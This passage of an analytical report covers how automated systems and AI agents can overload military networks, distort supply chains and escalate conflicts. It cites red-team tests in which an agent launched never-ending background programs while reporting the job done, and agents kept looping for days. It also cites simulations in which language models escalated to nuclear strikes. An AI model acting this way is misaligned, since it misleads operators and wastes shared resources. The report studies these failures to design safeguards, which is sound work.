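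Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter from its handbook on running reliable services, explains that its servers treat retries and new requests alike, because a retry will probably reach a different machine that has room. That makes sense in a data centre with hundreds of interchangeable machines. A headquarters with one server has nowhere else to send a retry, so it should put original requests first. Giving them priority only works if the server can recognise a retry, which is difficult when an AI agent rewords its request each time.

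Metastable failures are rare but often severe. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one lasted over three days. Because the sample comes from published reports, it leans towards large and embarrassing cases and cannot show how often a typical service fails this way. The researchers also explain that operators accept the risk because it saves money. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of them. This is much cheaper than buying ten databases, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 requests reach the one database.

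### Two outages at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and runs much of its own infrastructure without a person approving each step. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how some of that automation disrupted its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. The account does not mention AI agents, but it describes a flood that followed when ordinary programs interfered with each other.

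DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. They find it through the domain name system, which works like an address book. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Several independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the newest list into effect, so that the failure of one copy does no harm. That night the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
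2. The Planner went on producing newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old lists, and so deleted the list that was in force.

The database lost its address only because both actions occurred, and the automation could not repair the record. Engineers restored it by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

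The flood came after the database outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and it needs the database to keep the leases valid. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the lease manager tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they throttled incoming work and began restarting the lease managers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. This was a metastable failure, although AWS does not use the term, and the lease manager took three hours to recover after engineers had repaired the original fault.

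A network system then had to work through its own backlog, so new servers went into service before their connections were ready. An automatic health check alternately failed and passed them, removing working capacity each time they failed. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Afterwards AWS announced a rate limit based on queue length, a cap on how much capacity a health check can remove, and tests of the recovery process.

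An earlier AWS outage, on 7 December 2021, shows how a flood can also disable the tools for fixing it. According to AWS, a program that was adding capacity set off a surge of connections between two internal networks. The delays caused retries, which kept the link congested for almost seven hours. AWS's programs were supposed to wait longer between attempts when this happened, and AWS had tested this well, but a hidden fault stopped it from working. The congested network also carried the monitoring data, so the operators had to search logs for the cause. Their system for deploying repairs was on the same network.

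### AI agents with no stopping point

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Two of the tests concerned resource exhaustion.

In the first, a researcher who did not own the agents tried four ways of trapping them in a loop. The researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash correctly stopped after about three minutes. When asked to update a file and check whether it had gone out of date, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was done. In the third attempt, a second agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but the conversation ended after about six minutes. Finally, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer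 each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. They were still doing so nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage.

Sixty thousand tokens in nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, which would not strain any server, and the agents had been told to keep replying. The background programs are more worrying, because Ash started them in response to a routine request and they would have run until somebody noticed. A depot with several hundred agents could accumulate thousands of these programs. The Army is also concerned about cost, and according to DefenseScoop, the product manager for its planned network-defence agents has asked companies how they would keep token charges down.

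In the other test, a researcher sent an agent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after about ten. The agent did not warn its owner that its storage was filling up. Because a person produced the flood and the agent only accepted it, the failure had more to do with the missing limit on the mailbox than with AI. It still shows how little an outsider needs to disrupt a service. On a hypothetical radio link of 64 kilobits a second, one such attachment would take about 21 minutes to send, and ten would block the link for about three and a half hours.

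Both tests used models from early 2026 and a setup that its makers describe as messy and failure-prone. Newer agents may be better at ending tasks, but they can also start many more of them.

### Whether it has happened to armed forces

There is no publicly documented case of AI agents flooding a military network or computing service. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because armed forces have reasons to keep such a case quiet and most of their agents are new. In DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, warned of a different risk, that an agent could cut off an infantryman in combat by changing a network setting.

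The closest documented case happened on 27 October 1980 on the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains it in detail. Each node, a small computer that forwarded traffic, regularly sent all the others an update on how well its lines were working. It numbered these updates from 0 to 63, then started again at 0. To allow for the restart, a node treated one number as later than another if it was no more than 32 places ahead, counting 0 as the number after 63.

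Faulty hardware corrupted one update, so that three copies circulated with the numbers 8, 40 and 44. By the rule, 44 was later than 40, 40 was later than 8, and 8 was later than 44. Every node therefore kept accepting the copies as new and passing them on to its neighbours. Updates had priority over ordinary traffic, and processing them used up the nodes' memory and computing time. The network was unusable for several hours.

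Engineers restarted some nodes, which worked until they reconnected and received the same updates from their neighbours. They fixed the problem by instructing every node to ignore updates from the node where the updates had started, which was already out of service. Sending such an instruction normally took minutes, but it could now take three or four hours because it had to travel over the flooded network.

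The ARPANET's designers had limited each node to creating a dozen updates a minute. But the limit did not apply to forwarding updates, and the flood consisted entirely of forwarded ones. Rosen concluded that the network needed a way to detect when any high-priority process was using too many resources, whatever the reason.

### Choosing and combining load controls

Engineers have five main ways to keep one system from crowding out the rest: rate limits, reserved capacity, priority classes, increasing delays between retries, and rejecting excess load. All five work in ordinary conditions, but military use adds three difficulties, which the table compares.

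| Control | Urgent traffic surges | Every agent marks its requests urgent | The link is narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Blocks genuine extra requests along with faulty ones | Still works, because it ignores labels | Helps only if the sender's side enforces it |
| Reserved capacity | Protects urgent traffic up to the size of the reserve | Routine requests fill the reserve, unless it belongs to named systems | Leaves shares that may be too small to use |
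| Priority classes | Work until urgent traffic alone exceeds capacity | Have no effect | Work only if the radio or router also sorts by priority |
| Growing delays | Hold up urgent retries as long as routine ones | Still work, but spare nobody | Help, because each avoided retry saves time on the link |
| Refusal of excess load | Turns away urgent requests too, unless it follows priorities | Turns requests away regardless of need | Comes too late, after the request has crossed the link |

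**Rate limits** work only if they measure the load that requests put on the server. Google found that requests per second was often a poor measure, because one request can use far more computing than another, so Google measures processor time instead. This matters even more with AI. A request to summarise a day of intelligence reports may take thousands of times as much computing as a route query, so an agent can stay under a limit of 10 requests a second and still overwhelm the server. Limits on single agents also fail as the number of agents grows. Twenty agents each making 10 requests a second would send twice what the example server can handle, so each unit needs a limit for all its agents together.

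The limits on an armed force's systems should also add up to no more than the real capacity, because demand from those systems tends to peak at the same time, when an attack starts. In Google's example, a service with 10,000 processors allows its four largest customers up to 13,000 between them, on the assumption that they will not all need their full share at once. That is sensible for a company whose email and calendar services peak at different times.

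**Reserved capacity** avoids that problem but makes answers slower. If the example server gave each of the ten agents a fixed tenth of its capacity, no agent could harm another. But each would then have a small server that handles 10 requests a second and receives 8, and by the formula above the average answer would take 500 milliseconds instead of 50. It is better to reserve a share only for a few systems that cannot wait, such as the depot's drone-warning system, and to let others borrow it if they give it up as soon as those systems need it.

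**Priority classes** stop helping if every agent marks its requests urgent. The server then goes back to answering in order of arrival, and the nine agents in the example again get 26.5 of their 72 answers. An agent whose goal is to finish its own task has an incentive to do this. Google's system of four classes partly addresses the problem by letting the system where a request begins set the class. Every further request made on its behalf carries the same class by default, so a program further down the chain does not choose its own. Google can also give a customer a separate limit for each class. Under such a limit, a logistics unit could have, say, two urgent requests a second, and its officers would decide which requests to mark urgent. The ARPANET failure is a reason to limit even the highest class.

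Priority must also apply along the whole route. *Pre-emption*, an early technical note by Cerf on internet connections, gives the example of an important user whose computer has no free connections. Even if the network would give him priority, he cannot reach it unless his computer disconnects a less important user.

**Growing delays** are the most common rule for the sender. Under AWS's *Retry behavior*, the rules for its 2026 software tools, a program makes at most three attempts by default and waits a random time before each retry. The maximum wait doubles with every attempt, up to 20 seconds. The randomness keeps programs that failed together from all retrying at the same instant. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that growing delays ended the retry storm in their model. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, points out that delays postpone work without reducing it. Waiting does help if a client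 would otherwise have sent one request after another. But when many separate clients keep arriving, each new one starts at full speed because it has no information that the others are waiting.

During a long overload, senders also need a cap on the number of retries. Google lets each client retry only while retries make up less than 10 per cent of its requests. In Google's worst-case example, traffic then grows to 1.1 times its original level instead of almost three times. AWS gives each client a budget of 500 tokens (unrelated to the tokens of a language model) and deducts 14 for a retry after an ordinary fault, so about 35 failed retries use it up. But each client has its own budget, so a thousand newly started agents could send about 35,000 retries before their budgets ran out. Brooker's simulation of retry limits (2022) shows the same weakness. When he divided a fixed load among 1,000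 clients instead of 10, the budgets hardly restrained retries. In the same simulation, a circuit breaker that stopped all retries once failures crossed a limit tripped too early. An armed force that runs many short-lived agents should count their retries in one place.

**Refusal of excess load** protects the server only if refusing a request takes little work. Google notes that refusing a simple lookup takes almost as much work as answering it, so a server can become overloaded just by refusing requests. Google therefore makes the sender do part of the refusing. Each client compares the number of requests it has made in the last two minutes with the number the server accepted. When it has made more than twice as many, it starts to drop some of its own requests before sending them. This suits a low-bandwidth link, especially with a stricter ratio. At a ratio of 1.1 instead of 2, about one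 refused request crosses the link for every ten accepted ones. The method works less well for systems that send requests only occasionally, because they have few recent results to compare.

Refusing requests may be less effective against AI agents than against ordinary programs. A server can tell a client to retry in 30 seconds, and an ordinary program waits. According to tianpan.co's *Load Shedding Was Built for Humans. Agents Amplify the Storm You're Shedding* (2026), most agent software does not pass that message to the part that plans the work. The agent receives only a report that a tool has failed, so it makes a new plan and tries something similar. This source is one engineer's blog and offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to test. Before approving an agent, a reviewer can have the server refuse its requests for ten minutes and count the requests it sends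 during that time to all services, including those that did not refuse it.

A small shared service like the depot's can reasonably start with a limit on each unit's total use, a short queue, a common cap on retries and a small amount of capacity reserved for named systems. Priorities are also useful if people, rather than the agents, assign them. Someone needs to be responsible for the limits and able to raise them quickly, because limits based on a quiet month will be too low on the first day of fighting.

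### Warning signs and recovery

Total traffic is a poor alarm, since a service can be close to failure at a load that looks normal. Operators should watch for these signs instead:

- Answers take much longer although the number of requests has hardly changed.
- The queue holds more than the server can clear before its clients time out. In Isaacs and colleagues' example, the danger began at about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 more waiting to retry.
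- Retries make up a growing share of requests.
- The server is fully busy but gives fewer useful answers.
- The load stays high after its original cause has gone.
- Machines or connections drop out of service and return again and again.
- Background programs accumulate, or two agents exchange messages with no task left to finish.
- Monitoring data becomes patchy or stops. Operators can easily take this for calm.

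A person can misread these signs. Shapira and colleagues designed their loop test after an agent's owner saw what looked like an endless exchange between agents and, alarmed, shut one of them down. A user had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

Once a flood sustains itself, repairing the original fault will not end it, and someone has to reduce the load. Engineers did this by throttling or dropping requests in more than 55 per cent of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. Others restarted machines to empty the queues. A depot therefore needs to decide beforehand which agents to switch off first, and who may do it outside working hours. The command to stop them also needs a route that does not cross the shared network, because the flood could block it. For the same reason, the Army should test the kill switch for its planned network-defence agents while the network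 is flooded.

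## Keeping automated ordering from distorting a supply chain

A rate limit would have stopped the depot's transport agent from flooding the server, but it only counts requests, so it would not catch a single request for ten times too many tyres. When stock systems order from each other automatically, each can follow a sensible rule while the chain still runs out of parts or delivers them to the wrong place. The best-studied example is the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more than real need does, and the swings grow as orders pass up the supply chain.

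### Why orders swing more than need

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traced the bullwhip effect to four causes, each a reasonable way for a buyer to behave.

- **Demand signal processing.** A supplier forecasts from the orders it receives, which already include its customer's own adjustments, and then adds adjustments of its own.
- **Rationing.** Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order ask for more than they need.
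- **Order batching.** A depot that uses ten tyres a day but orders seventy every Monday gives its supplier one day of heavy demand and six of none.
- **Price variation.** Buyers stock up when prices are low. Military units seldom chase discounts, but a budget that expires at the end of the financial year could cause a similar rush.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated the least distortion that forecasting alone must cause. Suppose a depot forecasts its daily use of tyres as the average of the last *p* days. Each day it orders enough to cover the forecast for the lead time, the *L* days a delivery takes. With *L* = 4 and *p* = 10, one day on which the depot uses 10 extra tyres raises the average by 1 and the target stock by 4. The next order is therefore 14 above normal, 10 to replace the tyres and 4 to reach the new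 target. Ten days later the busy day drops out of the average, and the order is 4 below normal. If demand on one day is independent of demand on any other, the variance of orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of demand. In general:

order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

The formula is a lower bound because a depot that also keeps adjusting its safety stock adds further swings.

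If the next stage up has the same lead time and forecasts in the same way from the depot's orders, the two effects multiply to at least 2.12 × 2.12, or about 4.5. If both stages forecast from real demand, they behave like one stage with a lead time of 8 days, and the lower bound is 3.88. Sharing demand data therefore reduces the swings but does not remove them. Sharing helps more in longer chains. With four such stages, the lower bound is about 20 without sharing and 9.3 with it.

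Averaging over a longer period also helps, and it requires no data from anyone else. With *p* = 30, the bound for one stage falls to 1.30. But the depot then takes longer to detect a lasting rise in demand, such as one caused by the start of a war. In that case orders should exceed use for a while, because the pipeline has to fill.

The formula also shows how automation can worsen the distortion. Suppose an engineer switches the depot from daily to hourly ordering but leaves the software averaging the last ten periods. The truck still takes four days, so *L* is now 96 periods and the bound rises from 2.12 to about 205. To keep it at 2.12, the engineer would have to make the software average the last 240 periods.

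### How a shortage inflates orders

In a hypothetical shortage, three units need 100 radio batteries each, but the depot has only 200 and its software divides them in proportion to orders. If every unit orders 100, each gets about 67. If one unit's agent orders 300 instead, orders total 500, so that unit receives 200 × 300/500 = 120 batteries, more than it needs, and the other two receive 40 each.

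The other agents now have a reason to inflate their orders too. To get 100 of the 200 batteries, an agent must order as much as the other two combined. The second agent therefore orders 400, which would give it 100 batteries and leave the third with 25. The third responds by ordering 700. Orders now total 1,400 against a real need of 300, and the first agent, whose share has fallen to 43, would have to order 1,100 to get 100. Three agents cannot each place half of all orders, so orders keep growing until an outside limit stops them.

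The same thing can happen even if no agent is trying to outbid the others. Suppose each agent divides its need by the share of its last order that the depot filled, which seems a sensible correction. All three start by ordering the 100 batteries they need and receive two thirds of them. They then order 150 and receive 44 per cent, so they order 225. Each round multiplies the orders by 1.5, and after ten rounds each agent is ordering nearly 5,800 batteries and still receiving 67. Agents that reorder every minute would get that far in ten minutes, while supply clerks who order once a week would need ten weeks, and one of them would probably notice the problem.

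The factory then receives orders for more than 17,000 batteries. If it expands production to meet them, the agents will cancel most of their orders as soon as supplies recover. If the cancellations arrive too late, the units will end up with more batteries than they can store.

### Duplicate and lost requisitions in two wars

American forces ordered the same supplies more than once in both the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq. People caused this, mostly because they could not see what was already on its way.

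GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, describes containers whose papers listed the contents only as "general cargo". Port workers had to open them to find out what was inside and who should get it. Thousands of containers piled up, and new arrivals buried the old ones. In most cases nobody told units that their supplies had arrived, so they reordered items already in the theatre. Army aviation units reported a shortage of key parts, but the managers in charge of them said there were plenty in the theatre that nobody could find. According to GAO, the Army still kept its readiness rates high, partly because units swapped, rebuilt and bought parts locally.

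A companion audit of Army depots, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), listed manual processing of requisitions among the causes of delay. GAO reported that requisitions at the New Cumberland depot in Pennsylvania rose by 59 per cent and that the backlog of incoming goods grew from nothing to 49 days of work. The audit does not separate duplicate requisitions from genuine ones, so the 59 per cent increase does not measure distortion.

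Twelve years later, GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2003) again found many duplicate requisitions. It also found a $1.2 billion gap between the supplies sent to Army units in the theatre and those the units acknowledged receiving, though this does not prove that the goods were lost. Radio tags that would have identified the containers were not used consistently, and the tracking systems could not fully exchange data. Units short of tyres and tank track took parts from other vehicles. The findings were preliminary. The auditors had not verified all the data, and they had visited Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar but not Iraq.

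The same report cites the Pentagon's explanation of what went wrong in 1991. Requisitions took so long to process that units lost confidence in the system, abused the priority codes and submitted the same request several times. Automation can speed up processing and so remove one reason for ordering twice. But it cannot by itself correct wrong records, and it acts on them faster than a clerk would. A program that reorders whenever a receipt is missing would have repeated the mistakes of 1991, while one that treats every unconfirmed shipment as still on its way would never have replaced parts lost in the desert. Armed forces should therefore get tracking to work before they let software reorder based on it.

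### AI agents in simulated supply chains

Researchers usually test ordering with the beer game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next stage up. Deliveries take time, and both unsold stock and unfilled orders cost money. Human players tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order them again.

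In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. They ran each setup 30 times, for 25 weeks per run, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students who had played the same game. The best setup, built on the small model Qwen-3 4B, cost up to 80 per cent less than the student teams. But costs varied widely between identical runs. With GPT-5 mini, the average was 3,927 and the worst was 8,644. Orders differed little between runs at the retailer but far more at the factory, even when customers bought four units every week. The researchers call this the "agent bullwhip". Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers did not eliminate it, so the cause is probably a poor ordering policy and not just random variation in the answers.

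Further training of one shared model on simulated games did reduce costs. Qwen's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each stage to reduce only that stage's costs, the chain did worse than with no further training. An army whose services or units each tune an ordering agent to their own budgets could run into the same problem.

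Students are a fairly weak benchmark. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compares four current models with a simple formula that orders up to a fixed target. Under normal conditions, the chains run by GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all cost less than those run by a rule that imitates human players, but they cost 4, 16, 44 and 77 per cent more, respectively, than those run by the formula. The formula is therefore the better choice for routine restocking.

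In the same experiment, all four models kept the swings in orders below the swings in demand at every stage when the weather was normal. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found the opposite with three smaller models in a similar four-company chain, where the variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. The agents often ordered nothing for several periods and then placed a large order, although there was no fixed cost per order to justify this. The difference may be due to the stronger models that Joo and colleagues used. It may also be due to information, because they told every agent the true distribution of demand, whereas only Amar's retailer saw a forecast. Amar's numbers are also unstable. She used three demand sequences of 12 periods each, and in one case the same model facing the same demand produced a ratio of 8 in one run and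 134 in the next.

Warnings were harder for the current models to handle. In the typhoon experiment, a port lay between the overseas factory and the importer. On day 11 the agents learned of a 50 per cent chance that the port would close on day 17. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30. When the chance rose to 70 per cent, a formula that ordered extra stock equal to the expected loss added 14 units across the chain. Terra added 12.5, Sol 25.7, Sonnet 33.1 and Opus 46.8. On average the warning made all four chains more expensive, although the increase was statistically significant only for Opus and Sonnet. False alarms accounted for between 44 and 90 per cent of this loss.

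Sonnet's chain also shows how stock ends up in the wrong place. Before the port closed, Sonnet's wholesaler had been drawing goods out of the importer, the only company that the closure cut off from its supplier. The importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet's agents also gave little weight to goods already on order, a human failing that *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) has found in other language-model agents. After an intelligence warning about a port, army units could similarly fill their own stores and empty the depot that supplies them all.

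*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated drug shortages with a single buyer agent. Early alerts raised the buyer's stockpiling from 7.7 to 16.9 per cent, while total supply hardly changed. None of these experiments had several agents competing for a fixed stock, so the race in the battery example is a calculation that they did not test with language models. None simulated a military supply chain either.

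### Controls on automatic orders

Armed forces have published little about how they limit automatic supply orders, including any orders placed by software such as the Defense Logistics Agency's bots. Military conditions weaken each of the five controls compared below in a different way.

| Control | Effect of secrecy | Effect of cut communications |
|---|---|---|
| Shared demand data | Units withhold figures that could reveal a planned operation | Figures go out of date, and a silent unit can look fully stocked |
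| Allocation by verified need | The person checking may not be cleared to know the purpose | The supplier must use the last verified figure |
| Order ceilings | Little, except when a unit has to justify an exception | Little, if software at the unit enforces them |
| Cancellation of duplicates | Nobody can match orders for the same need on separate networks | Repeats arrive all at once, and cancellations may arrive after dispatch |
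| Human approval of unusual orders | The approver may not learn why the order is unusual | Orders wait, unless the unit has an allowance approved in advance |

Only allocation by verified need removes the reason to inflate orders in a shortage. In the battery example, each unit would get 67 whatever it ordered. Lee and colleagues recommend a version of this for companies, in which a supplier allocates scarce goods by past sales. Past use is a poorer guide for an army, since a unit about to attack may have used little so far. A staff officer would have to set each unit's entitlement from the operational plan, and could then decide that one unit needs its full 100. The figures for need should come from something hard to inflate, such as a count of radios in service, because an ordering agent that supplied the figures itself could inflate them instead of its orders.

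An order ceiling is cruder but much easier to introduce. Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. Costs fell by 25 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the reported saving is 3 per cent in one place in the paper and 22 per cent in another. In the battery example, a ceiling of 150 per unit would keep total orders at or below 450, so the factory would overestimate need by at most half. The ceiling should apply to everything a unit has on order, because an agent could otherwise split a large order into small ones. It also has to be easy to raise, because a unit that loses forty trucks to mines would need more than any peacetime ceiling would allow.

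Sharing demand data had a smaller effect in the same experiments. Showing all four agents the current customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. When the agents were also given five weeks of history and an analysis, the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. An army can protect some secrets by sharing only regional totals, because a tyre maker needs to know how many tyres the force is wearing out but not where. Reporting the totals a few days late would hide more but slow the response to real changes.

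To cancel duplicates reliably, the supply system must number each request when it is first made and attach that number to every repeat. Ordinary software should assign the numbers, because a language model may word the same request differently each time. Numbering would have caught many of the repeat orders of 1991 and 2003, but cancelling them would not have found the missing containers. A repeat order should therefore also prompt a search for the first shipment. Numbering does not catch inflated orders, since an order for 300 batteries when only 100 are needed is not a duplicate.

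Human approval works while unusual orders are rare. By the queue formula in the previous section, if a supply officer can check 20 orders an hour and receives 10, she will clear each in an average of six minutes, including the time it waits. If she receives 19 an hour on the first day of fighting, the average will be an hour. She can also miss a gradual rise. In the ten-round example, each order is only 50% larger than the one before, so a rule that compares each order with the previous one might never alert her. The software should compare each order with actual use, and show her what the unit already has on order and what other units have asked for.

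For routine supplies, a fixed ordering formula that averages demand over a long period, with a number assigned to each need and a limit on orders enforced at the unit, will probably work better than a more sophisticated AI agent. When stocks run short, the supplier should stop allocating them by order size, and a person should set the priorities.

All of these controls depend on how the software treats a unit that stops reporting. Communications can fail without enemy action. In 2005 GAO warned that some units might be unable to submit or track requisitions properly because the Army had not fully funded two new communications and tracking systems. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed for technical reasons, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. A military supply system that did the same would stop sending ammunition to a unit whose radio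 broke. The software should instead keep sending supplies at the unit's last confirmed rate of use, up to a preset limit, and alert a person that the unit has stopped reporting.

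## Limiting automatic reactions to an opponent's systems

When the depot's agents overload a server or order too many tyres, their own side can read their settings, change them and test the result. It can't do this with an opponent's system, because the two sides keep their rules for reacting secret and have not agreed on a design or tested their systems together. An opponent may also deceive a system deliberately. If it learns which signals make an air-defence battery fire, it can send cheap decoy drones that produce those signals, so that the battery wastes missiles and reveals its position.

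The main danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict intensifies although no side's leaders decided that it should. It can start when one side's automatic reaction triggers one from the opposing side, which triggers another in return, and so on.

### How fast reactions can grow

Suppose each automatic reaction is *k* times as strong as the action that triggered it. The *n*th reaction is then *k*ⁿ times as strong as the first action. If *k* is 1.2, the thirtieth reaction is about 237 times as strong as the first action. If *k* is 0.8, it is about a thousandth as strong, so the sequence has in effect died out. At one reaction a second, either outcome takes half a minute.

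The multiplier can exceed 1 even if neither side designs its systems to be aggressive. Suppose both sides program their systems to reply in exact proportion, but cautious engineers have set the sensors to overestimate every attack by 20 per cent. Each reply is then 1.2 times as large as the attack it answers, although both sides record it as proportionate.

The two sides will usually have different multipliers. If the opponent's system replies with 1.5 times the strength it receives and one's own replies with 0.6 times, each round trip multiplies the strength by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After thirty replies, or fifteen round trips, the strength has fallen to about a fifth of its initial level. One side can therefore stop the growth alone by keeping its multiplier below 1 divided by the opponent's. It needs a wide margin because it can only guess the opponent's multiplier.

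This calculation measures every action on a single scale, but no formula can say how many blocked network connections equal a sunk ship. Real reactions also jump at thresholds, so a system may not respond to nine probes and then fire a missile after the tenth. Multipliers change when ammunition runs low, leaders step in or one side gives up. The calculation also leaves out third parties, faked provocations and an opponent who attacks deliberately and will continue however mild the replies are.

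### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of competing automated systems driving each other to a result nobody wanted comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission completed that September, reconstructs what happened.

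At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the pace of sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3 per cent.

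The traders' programs then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. In 14 seconds the programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investment company's program sold faster as the volume rose, which led to more trading among the algorithms and raised the volume again.

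A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows automated activity when a measured limit is crossed. At 2:45:28 one stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the investment company's program kept selling for several more minutes.

A halt that applied to everyone in one market had helped, but separate halts by individual firms made things worse. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, and as these programs stopped, individual shares lost most of their buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

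SIPRI cites the crash as a precedent for harmful interactions between AI agents and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. That is roughly what shares lost on paper at the lowest point, and most of the value had returned by 3 p.m. The crash also started with a person's bad choice of a crude setting, which the algorithms then amplified.

### Whether a "flash war" is possible

Writers on autonomous weapons took the phrase "flash war" from this crash to describe an exchange between automated weapons that grows into a war before leaders can stop it. The comparison fits in that the trading firms were also rivals that kept their programs' rules secret and had never tested them together.

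Automatic reactions would in some ways be worse in war than in a market. No operator can halt both armies at once, as a market operator can halt all traders, and a missile strike can't be reversed the way exchanges can cancel trades afterwards.

Weapons are much less suited to a runaway exchange than trading programs are. A trading program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times for almost nothing, but an air-defence battery has a limited number of missiles, which are expensive and take time to fly and reload. If each exchange of salvos took ten minutes, thirty would take five hours, and leaders could intervene. In many cases, only one side would react automatically. In 1991 USS Jarrett's gun fired automatically at USS Missouri's chaff, but nothing on Missouri fired back automatically, so the chain ended after one burst.

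This objection is weaker where weapons are close together and fire within seconds, as drones and anti-drone guns may along a border. Even there, leaders still decide whether to go to war over a burst of automatic fire. They may have fewer options by then, especially if people have died and each side believes the other fired on purpose.

There is no publicly documented flash war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) studied the risk with a wargame at RAND, an American research institute. Human players worked through an invented future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems and could choose how independently these acted. Some players raised their systems' autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

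This was one exploratory game, and its designers had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so it cannot show how likely such a spiral is. The players' decisions about autonomy settings are more informative because they were human choices. They suggest that people may loosen the controls on automatic systems during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most damage. Wong and colleagues recommended that armed forces assess how new systems and new ways of using them could escalate a conflict.

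### Language models in simulated crises

Most experiments on AI and escalation have had language models play national leaders or their advisers. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguished models that advise people from models with authority to act in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Advice has no effect until a person accepts it, which slows any exchange. But they warned that decision-makers who come to rely on a model may carry out its proposals with little thought, leaving the model in charge in practice.

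Their own experiment had no human players. Eight copies of the same model each led an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation could choose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date and the one that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, had not had the training that makes commercial models follow instructions and avoid harm.

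*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeats the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and the neutral scenario. It scores each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Telling the model, in fewer than 50 words, to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average score by 57 per cent. Making the model's output less random reduced it by up to 48 per cent. The unmodified model took about six nuclear actions in ten runs, and with the de-escalation instruction it took none. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version.

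Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that. The result could also support restrictions, because if fifty words can make a model less aggressive, different words from a careless officer or an intruder might make it more aggressive.

#### Payne's nuclear games

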